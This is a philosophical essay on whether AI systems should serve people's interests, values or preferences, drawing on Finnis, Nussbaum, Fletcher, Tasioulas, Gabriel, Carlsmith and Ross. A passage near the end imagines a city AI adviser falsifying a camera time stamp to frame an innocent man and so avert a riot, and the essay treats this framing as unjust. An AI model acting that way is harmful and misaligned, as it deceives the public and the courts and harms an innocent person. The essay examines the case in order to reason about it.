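Mark Overvold raised a more damaging problem in 1980. The bus driver might know exactly what three winters without proper heating will be like and still want to give the money away more than she wants to do anything else with it. If her interest is whatever she most wants on balance, the gift serves her interest best. But a person sacrifices her interests only if she knowingly chooses something worse for her than another option. So on this view, neither the bus driver nor anyone else who acts on their considered wishes sacrifices anything. Only misinformed or weak-willed people could act against their own interests, which is nearly the opposite of what people mean by self-sacrifice.

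A desire theorist can allow for some sacrifice by counting later desires, since by January the bus driver may want the boiler more than she expected. But then she has made a sacrifice only if she has second thoughts, and a man who drowns saving a child has no later desires to count. Scanlon separates three questions that the wide notion treats as one: how good a life is for the person who lives it, how admirable it is, and whether it is the one to choose. Someone who gives up a valued ambition to help his family may end up with more joy and less stress than the ambition would have brought him. Scanlon thinks this person may still have made a net sacrifice, because he has lost what he would have accomplished.

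The usual reply is to limit which desires count. Parfit describes a version that includes only desires about one's own life. Overvold himself proposed counting a desire only if its object could not come about unless the person existed at the time. The bus driver's wish to be warm passes this test, but her wish that the town should have an observatory and the wish for the stranger's recovery both fail. The test has some awkward results. A mother's wish that her grown-up son should be happy also fails, though many people would say that his misery makes her life worse. And the bus driver's wish to be the person who pays for the observatory can pass, because its object includes her.

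Someone may be able to repair the test, but any limit that allows for self-sacrifice has to exclude from a person's interest some of the wishes she acts on, and these may be the ones that matter most to her. The bus driver went cold for the sake of the observatory. If her wish for the observatory falls outside her interest, a system that serves only her interest will ignore her main reason for going cold.

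None of this proves that what people value is worth valuing. A man who cares more about his football club's honour than about his own health may be making a mistake. G. E. Moore and, more recently, Susan Wolf hold that some goods matter even though they benefit no one. Overvold's argument depends only on the weaker claim that people knowingly give up their own good for other things.

It also doesn't settle what an AI system should do when a person's interests and values conflict. Scanlon gives well-being a larger role in a benefactor's thinking than in that of the person whose life it is, which suggests that the answer depends on the system's job. If the bus driver asks an assistant to draft her will, it should act more or less as a solicitor would. A good solicitor might mention the boiler but would not withhold the will until she bought one. A system that manages money for someone with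 advanced dementia is closer to a benefactor and should probably give more weight to that person's comfort.

Public decisions may call for yet another standard. Scanlon points out that measures such as John Rawls's primary goods, which include income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect, cover only the parts of a person's life that a theory of justice makes institutions responsible for. The designers of a city's AI adviser could likewise give it a limited list of interests to look after, without claiming that the list covers everything residents care about.

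### Preferences, values and procedures

An AI system based on preferences would treat the bus driver better in one respect than one based on interests, because it would count her wish for the observatory along with her wish for warmth. As Scanlon notes, the preferences in formal theories of social choice can be about anything the society has to decide, not only the life of the person who has them. A pluralist who objects to a preference-based system therefore has to object to what it does with her values, since it doesn't leave them out.

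Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, makes this kind of complaint against preference-based utilitarianism, which he suspects is close to the default position among leading figures in AI. His main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He reads Russell's book *Human Compatible* as assuming that the right act is whatever maximises the fulfilment of human preferences. One of his objections is that this view could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Roman spectators wanted it. Another is that ethics includes reflection on what our preferences should be, so the preferences we have can't be the final measure of value. The bus driver wants the observatory because she thinks it would be good for the town. If she came to believe the children would hate it, she would want something else.

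Tasioulas proposes a humanistic ethics for AI, and the first of its three main features is pluralism. Well-being has several elements, such as achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and morality has several components, including justice, fairness, charity and the common good. He doubts that any single concept could organise all these values. Human rights cannot do so, because AI can damage the environment in ways that matter apart from their effects on people, and because nobody has a right to mercy. Trustworthiness cannot either, since a system has to comply with other values to be trustworthy. He adds that some values are incommensurable, so there may be several acceptable choices and no best one.

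Tasioulas uses bail as an example of what goes wrong without pluralism. In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat a bail decision as fundamentally a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Tasioulas objects that a judge should also consider how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the people who depend on the accused. An algorithm could predict better than judges and still make worse bail decisions.

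The next feature he describes is a concern for procedures as well as outcomes. A cancer patient mostly wants the right diagnosis and cares little whether it comes from a doctor or a machine, but criminal sentencing seems different. Even if a robot judge gave less biased sentences than a human one, Tasioulas thinks something would be lost, because the defendant would no longer be judged by a fellow citizen who shares in human solidarity and whom others can hold to account. This is a better case for values beyond interests than the bail example, because the defendant might well get a fairer sentence from the machine. But a defender of interests could reply that being judged by a fellow citizen is itself one of the defendant's interests, and Tasioulas's example doesn't rule that out.

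The last feature is participation. Tasioulas follows Raz in holding that successful engagement with valuable pursuits is at the core of well-being. A government therefore couldn't supply well-being by putting a happiness drug in the water, as it could if well-being were just pleasure or satisfied preferences. He infers that a basic income may not make up for the jobs that AI eliminates, unless people can find the same fulfilment in art, friendship, play or religion. An interest-based account with a suitable list of interests could accept all this. Only his point about politics clearly goes further. He values democratic participation partly because it affirms that citizens are free and equal, not just because it leads to better decisions.

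Gabriel also gives practical reasons for moving from interests to values. A principle can combine several of the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm others. An assistant that followed it would carry out the bus driver's instructions about her own savings but refuse to help her take her sister's. When a decision affects many people, principles can also take account of how well off people are relative to each other, what choices they have made, and whether an action crosses a moral line. Principles can cover the natural environment too, which an account based on interests may overlook.

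Choosing the principles is difficult. Gabriel's candidates include an ethic of virtue, which would have an AI system be compassionate, generous and wise, and an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds, which he compares with the Ubuntu tradition in sub-Saharan Africa. These could lead to very different systems, and people disagree about them more than about whether health is good for you. Gabriel therefore proposes looking for a fair way to select principles when people disagree, instead of looking for the true moral theory.

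Accounting for more than interests is also technically harder. Gabriel expects reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward, to fit best with moral theories based on maximising something, such as utilitarianism. Rights are harder to accommodate because they forbid some actions however much good would come of them. This gives engineers a reason to prefer a single score, but it isn't evidence that a single score captures what matters.

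### What happens if one value is missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that human value has more than one dimension and that losing just one could make the future worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this claim in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. In Yudkowsky's examples, a civilisation without boredom might replay a single perfect experience for ever, one that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone into machines that simulate a happy life, and one that didn't care about consciousness might fill the universe with flourishing that nobody feels.

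Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become a bad guide once people optimise for it. In familiar situations, a slightly wrong measure of value rises and falls with true value. But a very powerful optimiser searches far beyond those situations, where the two may be unrelated. The future that scores highest on the wrong measure might then be no better than one picked at random.

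How bad it is to leave out a value depends on how the values combine. Suppose the worth of a future depends on pleasure and variety, each scored from 0 to 10, and a system that cares only about pleasure replays one perfect experience forever, scoring 10 for pleasure and 0 for variety. This future is worth 10 out of 20 if we add the scores, but 0 out of 100 if we multiply them. Yudkowsky's claim requires something like multiplication, at least for some values. Carlsmith's view seems closer to addition, since he dislikes the simulation machines but would give up a lot to have them instead of a universe of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless future.

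He also doubts that small errors are generally so destructive. He cites Katja Grace's comparison with human faces, which are "fragile" in the sense that a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but systems that learn to draw faces almost never leave off the nose. This is a good reply to the fear that a system will learn human values slightly wrong. It is less reassuring if designers leave a value out on purpose, for example because they have decided that only people's interests count.

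Carlsmith's main criticism is that the argument counts against other humans too. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with endless repetition or with life in a simulation. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness agree on most everyday questions with those who want only to minimise suffering, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. If a good future required exactly the right values, people couldn't trust anyone else with it, or even their own future selves, since falling in love or reading a book could change their values. People's values might converge if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

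He concludes that the problem is partly one of power. People have never had identical values, and checks and balances help them live together by stopping any one person from remaking the world. He doesn't find this very comforting, because AI may upset the balance, and a world shared among several systems with worthless goals would not be much better than a world run by one such system.

Yudkowsky's three examples, variety, contact with reality and conscious experience, could all go on a list of things that make a life good for the person living it. They therefore count against short lists of interests more than against interests as such. The observatory is a harder case for a defender of interests, but Carlsmith's point about power applies to it. An assistant that gives no weight to telescopes does little damage as long as the bus driver can ignore its advice and sign her will.

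## Theories that give human interests many dimensions

A defender of interests can answer Yudkowsky with a longer list of things that are good for people, and philosophers have already written several. The lists overlap a good deal, but philosophers give quite different reasons for what they include, and those reasons matter more to the flatness charge than the length of the list.

Suppose the observatory has opened and a twelve-year-old called Amina goes every Friday. She has learned why Saturn's rings seem to vanish about every fifteen years, she thinks the planet is the loveliest thing she has ever seen, and she has made two friends in the queue for the telescope. A hedonist would judge how good these visits are for her only by how much she enjoys them.

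### Finnis's basic goods

John Finnis is a legal philosopher in the natural law tradition, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) lists his basic human goods as life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Practical reasonableness means using one's own intelligence to decide what to do and what kind of person to be. Religion includes thinking carefully about whether anything lies behind the order of the universe. Finnis considers this important even for people who conclude that nothing does. On a Friday, Amina gets knowledge, aesthetic experience, sociability and perhaps play.

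Finnis leaves curiosity off his list because it is only an urge, and knowledge is the good that makes the urge worth following. He leaves out a healthy brain because it is a condition for having knowledge. He also excludes Rawls's primary goods, such as wealth and opportunity, because people want them for what they can do with them.

Finnis thinks the goods left on the list are self-evident. *Vignettes of insight* explains that he offers no proof of them because a proof would have to appeal to something more basic than the good in question, which would then not be basic. One can only describe the good and ask whether the listener agrees that it is worth having for itself. Finnis cites surveys by anthropologists and philosophers, who found that every human society values life, teaches its young, plays and knows friendship. But he treats the surveys as reminders of what people can find worthwhile,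 because the fact that everyone values something doesn't prove that it is good.

He gives an additional argument that knowledge is a good. Anyone who seriously denies this must think the denial is worth making because it is true, so she treats truth as worth having and contradicts what she says. But this doesn't establish enough for an account of interests. She might be trying to talk a friend out of a doctorate, in which case she values the truth for its effects. Even if she values truth for its own sake, it doesn't follow that knowing it benefits anyone.

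Finnis and his followers have changed the list over the years. The version in NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* adds marriage, puts aesthetic experience in the same entry as knowledge, and pairs play with skilled work. *Vignettes of insight* reports that Finnis now places play and beauty within the goods of knowledge and excellence in performance. It isn't obvious that Amina's delight in Saturn is a kind of knowledge, and someone who thinks beauty has its own importance may prefer the older list.

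Neither version includes justice. In this tradition, morality requires people to choose reasonably among the options that the basic goods make available. According to *Natural Law*, natural law theorists work out principles of justice, including human rights, by reflecting on those goods. So if the observatory's staff turned away children from the poor side of town, Finnis could say that the staff were choosing unreasonably, without adding an eighth benefit that the children had lost.

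### Nussbaum's capabilities

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, starts from the question "What is each person able to do and to be?" The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this approach alongside Sen, and her version has a list of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, such as safety from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
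- affiliation, or living with others and having their respect
- living with concern for other species and the natural world
- play
- control over one's political and material environment.

A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, and a functioning is actually doing or being it. In Sen's example, a fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat. Amina's opportunity to study the planets depends partly on her education and partly on her circumstances, such as whether a bus runs on Friday evenings. The boy next door has the same opportunity but spends his Fridays playing football. Nussbaum thinks governments should protect such opportunities and let adults choose whether to use them. She allows more compulsion for children, such as compulsory schooling, because their capabilities as adults depend on it.

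This makes Nussbaum's list less open to the charge of paternalism than a list of achievements would be. An assistant built on it could tell the boy's mother that the observatory runs free classes for adults, and drop the subject if she isn't interested. Nussbaum makes one exception, for respect. If a government gave every citizen a penny, then treated those who paid it back with respect and humiliated those who didn't, the citizens would have a choice, but she thinks nobody should have to buy respect.

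Nussbaum calls two of the ten, practical reason and affiliation, "architectonic", meaning that they organise the other eight and run through them. She says that people who have plenty to eat but no say in planning their own diet and health are receiving the kind of care we give to infants. Similarly, a health service that ignores patients' need for privacy fails to treat them as social beings, even if it cures them. An AI system can therefore provide the right amounts of health and education and still go wrong in how it provides them.

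Nussbaum decides what belongs on the list by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She excludes being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head because it isn't important enough, but includes education for a child with Down syndrome, even though the child might be content without it. She admits that dignity is vague, and wants people to argue for each item by tracing its connections with others. Her case for play, for example, begins with women who work all day and then do all the housework, which leaves them little time for friends or politics.

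Nussbaum also insists that the ten capabilities differ in kind. A government that suppresses someone's religion can't make up for it by giving him more food or money. This answers the complaint that appealing to interests reduces everything to amounts of one thing.

However, Nussbaum wrote the list to say what a minimally just society owes its citizens, not as a theory of what is good for people. She declines to give a complete account of value because citizens with different religions and philosophies have to be able to accept the result. She had already presented the list as a guide for politics and constitutions in *Human Rights and Human Capabilities* (2007). Sen is more cautious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, he holds that no list is complete, since any list should remain open to revision. A designer who turns the ten capabilities into a target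 for a personal assistant is therefore using them for a purpose that neither Nussbaum nor Sen had in mind.

### Human nature and engagement

Perfectionism offers a more ambitious explanation of what is good for people. As a theory of well-being, it holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she develops and exercises characteristically human capacities, such as reasoning and living with others. (Raz's political perfectionism is a separate view about what the state should promote.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* attributes an explanation of this kind to Aquinas, for whom a thing is good for us because it perfects us, given our nature. On this view, astronomy is good for Amina because it develops her human capacity to understand the sky.

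Nussbaum objects that human nature also includes harmful capacities, such as cruelty. Nobody would say that parents had stunted a child by never letting her enjoy humiliating people. Perfectionists can reply that only some capacities count, or that cruelty is a bad way of exercising a capacity that people could use well. But they then need a way to tell good development from bad, and facts about human nature don't seem to provide one. Nussbaum concludes that we can learn from an account of human nature what we are able to do, but not what to value.

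Another worry about both objective lists and perfectionism is that they can count something as good for a person who doesn't care about it. Amina's older brother, who has to go with her on Fridays, learns the same facts about Saturn but hates every minute, so it is unclear whether he benefits. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, quotes Peter Railton's remark that it would be an "intolerably alienated" conception of someone's good if it could fail to engage him. Hybrid theories hold that something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and she also enjoys it, wants it or cares about it. Kagan discusses such a view in "Well-Being as Enjoying the Good" (2009). On a hybrid theory, the brother doesn't benefit from astronomy until he starts to like it, and a man who loves counting blades of grass doesn't benefit from that either, assuming it is worthless.

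Guy Fletcher instead argues that each good on his list (achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue) already contains a favourable attitude. Nobody can have a friend without feeling some affection for them, or achieve an aim without having had it. He doesn't require any further attitude towards the good itself. His example is an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If pleasure is on the list, it is good for the ascetic even though he wishes he weren't feeling it. A strict hybrid theorist, who says that nothing benefits a person unless she welcomes it, would have to disagree.

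Requiring engagement makes it harder to benefit people without involving them, which is good in a theory that might guide a powerful AI system. But it also brings back the problem of adapted preferences. If everyone has told a girl since she was five that science isn't for girls, she may look through a telescope and feel nothing. On a hybrid theory, the experience then does her no good. The theorist can still say that she would gain from coming to care about astronomy, which seems right, but then an AI assistant has a reason to try to change her attitudes as well as to respect them.

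### Stand-ins for justice, compassion, beauty and truth

These lists can include much of what pluralists care about. But each entry has to be good for a person, so it often differs slightly from the value it corresponds to. For each value, the table gives the nearest entries on the two longest lists.

| Value | Nearest item for Finnis | Nearest item for Nussbaum | How the stand-in differs |
|---|---|---|---|
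| Justice | Sociability, which includes peace between people; principles of justice come from choosing reasonably among the goods | Affiliation, which includes equal respect; political control over one's environment | A woman can live in peace and have her neighbours' respect while a court she never hears about convicts innocent strangers |
| Compassion | Sociability, which at its fullest is friendship | Affiliation, which includes showing concern and imagining another person's situation | The stand-in benefits the person who cares; compassion is concern for the one who suffers, who may be a stranger |
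| Beauty | Aesthetic experience | Senses, imagination and thought | An experience needs someone to have it; a valley may be beautiful when nobody is there |
| Truth | Knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought; practical reason | Knowledge is someone's grasp of a truth; people may also want a record to be accurate even if nobody will read it |

Fletcher's list has no separate entry for beauty or truth. He suggests that when knowledge seems to benefit someone, the benefit may really come from achieving an aim or exercising an intellectual virtue. Compassion could come under virtue, but only if being virtuous is good for the virtuous person.

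Justice is the subject of Nussbaum's theory rather than one of her ten capabilities. It requires, at a minimum, that everyone have enough of all ten. Equal respect is part of what everyone should have.

A defender of interests can accept that the stand-ins leave out the things in the last column and still deny that those things have any value of their own.

### Listing goods and explaining them

Fletcher takes from Crisp a distinction between enumerative and explanatory theories. An enumerative theory lists the things that are good for people, while an explanatory theory explains why they are good. Fletcher illustrates the difference with the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, and the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them. Desire theories are explanatory, and to get a list from one we have to find out what the person wants. Fletcher treats hedonism as a list with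 one item, though many philosophers contrast it with objective list theories. Aristotle offers both a list and an explanation, since he describes what a good human life contains and connects it with the function of a human being.

An account of human interests can list many dimensions without being pluralist, because every item may be on the list for the same reason. Suppose a city's AI adviser rates a proposed park on twelve dimensions, including health, friendship, play and contact with nature. If its designers chose the twelve because each one predicts how satisfied people are with their lives, the adviser has a single value, life satisfaction, and twelve ways of estimating it. If a new study found that friendship doesn't affect satisfaction, the designers would have no reason to keep it on the list.

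In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) defends a theory that is pluralist about both which things are good for people and why they are good. His examples of basic goods include loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure, and he does not identify any underlying feature that they share. On his view, friendship is good for people in itself, rather than as a means to some further good.

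Perfectionism falls in between. It gives one explanation for everything on its list, but the items needn't be interchangeable. A perfectionist can hold that knowledge and friendship both develop human nature, and that no amount of knowledge makes up for having no friends, just as a plant needs both water and light. Perfectionists can therefore avoid the objection that appealing to interests reduces every benefit to an amount of one thing.

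She has more trouble with the complaint about valuing things for the wrong reason. Amina's friends might be hurt to learn that she spends time with them to exercise her capacity for affiliation. The perfectionist should answer that this explains why friendship is good for Amina and is not supposed to be her motive. That seems a fair answer for Amina, but it is less clearly open to an AI system whose designers have made developing her capacities its goal, because the system would support the friendship only as long as it developed them.

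### Are the lists arbitrary?

Finnis lists seven items, Nussbaum ten and Fletcher six. Without an explanation of why each item is included, it can look as though each philosopher simply wrote down what they like.

Fletcher replies that every theory of well-being has this problem. If we ask a hedonist why pleasure is good for people, she probably can't say much except that it is. A desire theorist has the same trouble explaining why getting what we want is good for us. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and a list theorist's explanations stop at friendship and achievement. Fletcher grants that a deeper explanation is better if other things are equal, but he thinks they aren't equal here, because desire theories imply that far too many things benefit us, such as the recovery of Parfit's stranger on the train.

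He also describes how to test a list. To see whether an item is missing, one can compare two people who have the same amount of everything on the list, where only one of them also has the extra item. For example, two sisters might be equally happy, successful and loved, but only one has ever been moved by music. If she seems better off, that is some evidence that aesthetic experience belongs on the list. To see whether an item should be removed, one can compare two people who differ only in how much of it they have, and ask whether the person with less is any worse off.

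The tests are not conclusive, and Fletcher doesn't claim they are. The musical sister may seem better off only because we imagine her enjoying the music, which would already count as pleasure. Or we may be thinking of what the music leads to, such as friendships in a choir. He defers the tests for autonomy, aesthetic appreciation, love and freedom.

His reply does show that lists are not uniquely arbitrary, but a theory with six unexplained goods leaves more unexplained than a theory with one. Lists also raise a practical problem. Philosophers can leave a disagreement about whether knowledge is a basic good unresolved, but a company that builds an assistant has to choose a list or let training determine one. The tests depend on the judgment of whoever carries them out, and people from a monastery and people from a start-up may disagree about the sisters.

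Fletcher has a better answer to the related charge that lists are authoritarian. Even if knowledge is good for Amina's brother, it doesn't follow that anyone may force it on him. A theory of well-being covers what is good for him and leaves open what others may do about it. Hedonists need the same distinction, because they have to say that pleasure is good for the ascetic without claiming that his friends may force it on him.

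### Positive alignment

Laukkonen, Krier and their co-authors apply this many-sided view of interests to AI. They think alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and that a system can pass every safety test without doing people much good. They define positive alignment as the development of AI systems that remain safe and cooperative while actively supporting "human and ecological flourishing". The systems should do this in a way that is pluralistic, context-sensitive, "user-authored" and "polycentric", meaning that many legitimate bodies share oversight and none controls it alone.

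One paper sorts theories of the good life into four families, without choosing between them: hedonic, desire-based, objective list and perfectionist. In its example, developing virtues helps people achieve meaningful goals, achieving those goals satisfies their desires, and satisfaction makes them happy. A well-designed system would encourage this whole cycle.

This is a plausible description of many good lives, but it combines the theories only if they are treated as lists. A hedonist can agree with every step in the example and conclude that virtue, achievement and satisfied desires are only means to happiness. A perfectionist can also agree with every step and say that the happiness is a welcome side effect. The four families disagree about why things are good, and knowing what causes what doesn't settle that.

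The theories disagree when the cycle breaks. Suppose a doctor has spent years on a treatment for a rare disease. The work is admirable and she wants to finish it, but it makes her miserable. An assistant that considers only her happiness would encourage her to give up. One that considers her desires would help her carry on, and one guided by perfectionism might do so even if she had begun to lose interest. Laukkonen and colleagues could reasonably say that designers don't know which theory is true, so they should look for options that do well on all four. That is sensible advice when such an option exists, but when none does, the system still needs some way to choose.

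Laukkonen and colleagues want systems to reason about many goods and the trade-offs between them, and they conclude that a single reward signal cannot capture flourishing. They cite Tyler VanderWeele's work on measuring flourishing and the Flourishing AI Benchmark, an early test for AI models. But in their abstract they also write of "maximizing human flourishing". If the goods don't reduce to one, it isn't clear what a system would maximize, so it is probably best to read the phrase loosely.

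They would guard against paternalism by letting users and communities decide what goals a system pursues. A user could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions or one that holds her to her long-term plans. They call this "consented guidance", as opposed to "technocratic imposition". They also imagine a market in sets of values for AI systems, where a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity.

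This protects the translator whose assistant tries to get her to stop working all night, as long as she can pick a different assistant. It does less for people who live with somebody else's choice, such as a fourteen-year-old whose parents bought the package. She didn't write the values in it and can't switch to another provider. Under the proposal, members of a group should be free to leave or set up their own version, which works better for adults in an online forum than for children at home.

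Letting users set the goals also changes what the system aims at. If the retired bus driver asks for help in leaving her money to the observatory, a user-authored system will help, whether or not the gift is good for her. If she asks for an assistant that ignores her health altogether, the same principle seems to allow that too. The system is then closer to following her values or informed preferences than her interests. One could answer that self-direction is so large a part of flourishing that respecting it always serves her interests, but that again makes "interests" very broad. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when, if ever, a system may resist what a user says she wants in order to protect her long-term flourishing.

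### Does ecological flourishing belong?

The definition of positive alignment mentions ecological flourishing alongside human flourishing. An account based on interests may not be able to include ecological flourishing, depending largely on what that phrase means.

Healthy rivers give people clean water, so some of the value of ecosystems comes from serving human interests. Nussbaum's list goes a little further, since it includes being able to live with concern for animals, plants and the natural world. If that ability is part of a good human life, a town that loses its last wood loses more than timber and shade. But the loss is still to the townspeople, and it would disappear if they moved away.

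Laukkonen and colleagues write that defining flourishing only in human terms is becoming untenable, and that systems must weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of other animals. Their account is still based on interests, but it includes those of other animals, because a pig's life can go well or badly for the pig. Nussbaum likewise thinks that her approach can support a theory of what justice requires for animals. Laukkonen and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI systems might one day have welfare of their own, which would extend the account to them too.

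They also mention conserving biodiverse ecosystems, which is harder to fit in. Imagine an uninhabited island where goats, descended from a few that sailors left behind, are eating the last plants of a rare species. Nobody visits the island, and the plant has no medical use. If only the interests of people and animals count, the goats should probably be left alone. A conservationist may want to remove them for the sake of the plant or the island.

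A perfectionist could include plants by saying that they too have natures, and do well when they grow and set seed. But then the cholera bacterium also has a good of its own, and we can't justify ignoring it by saying that it fails to flourish. An island is even harder to include, because it isn't a living thing with a nature to fulfil. A forest may need a fire that kills half its trees in order to renew itself, and it is hard to say whose interest the fire serves.

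Laukkonen and colleagues don't say whether they would protect the plant for its own sake. If they would, positive alignment already includes a value that isn't anyone's interest. An AI system managing the island would need to settle this question before deciding what to do about the goats.

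## Whether justice can be reduced to people's interests

If Finnis and Nussbaum can work out what justice requires from their lists of human goods, an AI system that understood human interests well enough would not need justice as a separate aim. Gabriel gives two cases that suggest that it would need this aim. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but he has no right to steal, except perhaps in very unusual circumstances. It could be wrong to make a scapegoat of an innocent person to prevent violence, even if society as a whole would benefit. Gabriel adds that it would also be wrong for an AI system to do these things.

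### Theft and scapegoats

Theft is one of the easier cases for the view that justice reduces to people's interests. If a man steals his neighbour's bicycle, he gains a bicycle, while the neighbour loses one and probably loses sleep over it too. An assistant that counted both people's interests would refuse to help him pick the lock. The case is harder when the thief gains more than the victim loses. Suppose a cleaner could take £50 from a millionaire who never checks his wallet, and spend it on winter shoes for her son. If we only add up the effects on the two of them, she should take the money.

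Some people will accept this and point out that taxes do much the same thing. Others will say that almost everyone, including the cleaner, is better off in a society where people can rely on keeping what they own. That is a good reason to have property rules and to build assistants that follow them, and it probably applies to most thefts.

The scapegoat case is harder. Someone has killed a child, and a crowd outside the police station will riot tonight, killing three people, unless the police charge somebody. The city's AI adviser controls the street cameras and could change a time stamp to frame a man who was sleeping rough nearby. If prison would reduce his well-being by 30 units and each death would mean a loss of 40, framing him would do 30 units of harm and prevent 120.

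One response is that people might find out and stop trusting the courts, which would do far more damage in the long run. That is often true, but it depends on how likely discovery is, and a system that controls all the cameras might make it very unlikely. The response also seems to leave out the man's main complaint, which he would have even if nobody ever learned that the evidence was false.

A defender of interests in the natural law tradition can refuse to decide these cases by adding up interests. On this view, human well-being includes the good of everyone involved, so the thief acts against it by stealing, and a city that frames an innocent man acts against it by attacking his good. Treating him as a mere tool is incompatible with his good as a person, so the city must rule it out before it adds anything up. Gabriel's cases would then be objections to maximising interests, and an AI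 system could still take interests as its target.

But death is also contrary to the good of the three people who die in the riot. The natural lawyer therefore needs to distinguish attacking someone's good from failing to protect it. Finnis does this by holding that nobody may choose directly against a basic good. The philosopher Thomas Hurka describes a similar view in a survey of theories of value. Some philosophers think that if life is intrinsically good, people have a duty to promote it and a separate, stronger duty to respect it by not destroying it. This would explain why it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five.

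So far the reply does explain something, but it has more difficulty with punishing the guilty. Suppose the police catch the real killer, and he gets the sentence the rough sleeper would have had, in the same cell. Prison is bad for him too, since he loses his friends, his work and probably some of his health. Most people think the city may do this to him but not to the rough sleeper. The difference is that he killed a child, which is not a fact about how prison affects either man's well-being. Finnis explains punishment as restoring a fair balance between the offender and the people who kept the law. He may be right, but this explanation relies on an idea of fairness, so the reply has assumed part of what it was supposed to explain.

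A defender of interests could instead say that prison is worse for the innocent man than for the guilty one. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, a paper on how desert affects the value of an outcome, mentions accounts that include just treatment on an objective list of interests. Suppose two women enjoy their lives equally and get what they want equally often, but a neighbour secretly opens one woman's letters. If her life is going worse for that reason alone, then the innocent man also loses something that the guilty man does not, and a welfarist can distinguish the two prisoners even if they are equally miserable.

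However, the adviser has to identify framing the man as unjust before it can count the injustice as a harm to him, so it still needs an account of justice. The harm is also only one more number to add, like the translator's control over her working hours. If unjust treatment does the man a further 50 units of harm, framing him does 80 units in total and still prevents 120. Even if the designers raised the 50 to 100, the adviser would frame him if the riot were going to kill four people.

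### Ross's two worlds

The scapegoat case concerns what a city does to someone, but justice may also matter in how things turn out, whoever is responsible. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher and a pluralist about both goods and duties, argued for this in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagines two states of the universe with equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. Ross thinks hardly anyone would hesitate to call the first much better. Since the totals are the same, he concludes that it is good in itself for happiness to go to those who merit it. He uses "justice" to mean only this, though Skelton (2024) points out in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* that Ross knew the word covers many other things.

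We can simplify each world to two people. Let p be a person's pleasure and v their virtue, with v = 1 for the virtuous person and v = 0 for the vicious one.

| World | Virtuous person's pleasure | Vicious person's pleasure | Total of p + v | Total of p(1 + v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just | 9 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| Unjust | 1 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

If we add up pleasure and virtue, both worlds score 11. Ross would not add them this way, because he holds that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Skelton finds this implausible, since it seems worth losing a little virtue to prevent a great deal of pain. But ranking virtue above pleasure doesn't break the tie, because the two worlds contain the same amount of virtue.

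Perhaps people prefer the just world only because they expect it to stay pleasant, whereas a world that rewards cruelty will soon have more cruel people in it. Ross faced a similar objection when he argued that virtue is good in itself. He compared two worlds with equal pleasure, one where everyone is virtuous and one where everyone is vicious. A hedonist can object that virtuous people would produce more pleasure. Ross answers by supposing that the virtuous world also has much more disease, which makes the totals equal again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* calls this a good response, but notes that the hedonist can reply that virtuous people are more likely to find a cure. For the just and unjust worlds, one could suppose that both will end tonight. The just one still seems better, though we may doubt how far to trust our intuitions about such a case.

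A defender of interests who thinks well-being has several dimensions can give a better answer. She can say that virtue and pleasure interact within a life, so that a virtuous person benefits more from the same pleasure. Suppose a person's well-being is p(1 + v), where p is pleasure and v is virtue, which is 1 for the virtuous person and 0 for the vicious person. In the just world, the virtuous person has 9 × 2 = 18 units and the vicious person has 1, for a total of 19. In the unjust world, they have 2 and 9, for a total of 11. She can prefer the just world because it contains more well-being, without treating justice as a further value.

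But she then has to say that the same pleasure benefits a vicious person less. It is plausible that a cruel landlord gains little from the pleasure of evicting a family, and Feldman's suggestion about pleasure in ugly things would support this. But if the landlord and a kind nurse enjoy the same dinner equally, the formula implies that it does the nurse twice as much good. The result is stranger for pain. A toothache of −4 counts as −8 for the nurse and −4 for the landlord. Perhaps the nurse deserves the dentist's last dose of anaesthetic more than he does, but it is hard to believe that his toothache is only half as bad for him as hers is for her. The formula also assumes that being virtuous makes one's own life go better, which many people doubt.

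We could also read the same numbers by treating p as the whole of a person's well-being and p(1 + v) as the value that well-being contributes to the world, given what the person deserves. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* uses graphs, an idea from Feldman and Kagan, with well-being on the horizontal axis and this contribution on the vertical axis. The totals are still 19 and 11, but now the dinner is just as good for the landlord as for the nurse, and it is less good that he should have it. This is no longer welfarism, because the value of the outcome depends on what people deserve as well as on how well off they are.

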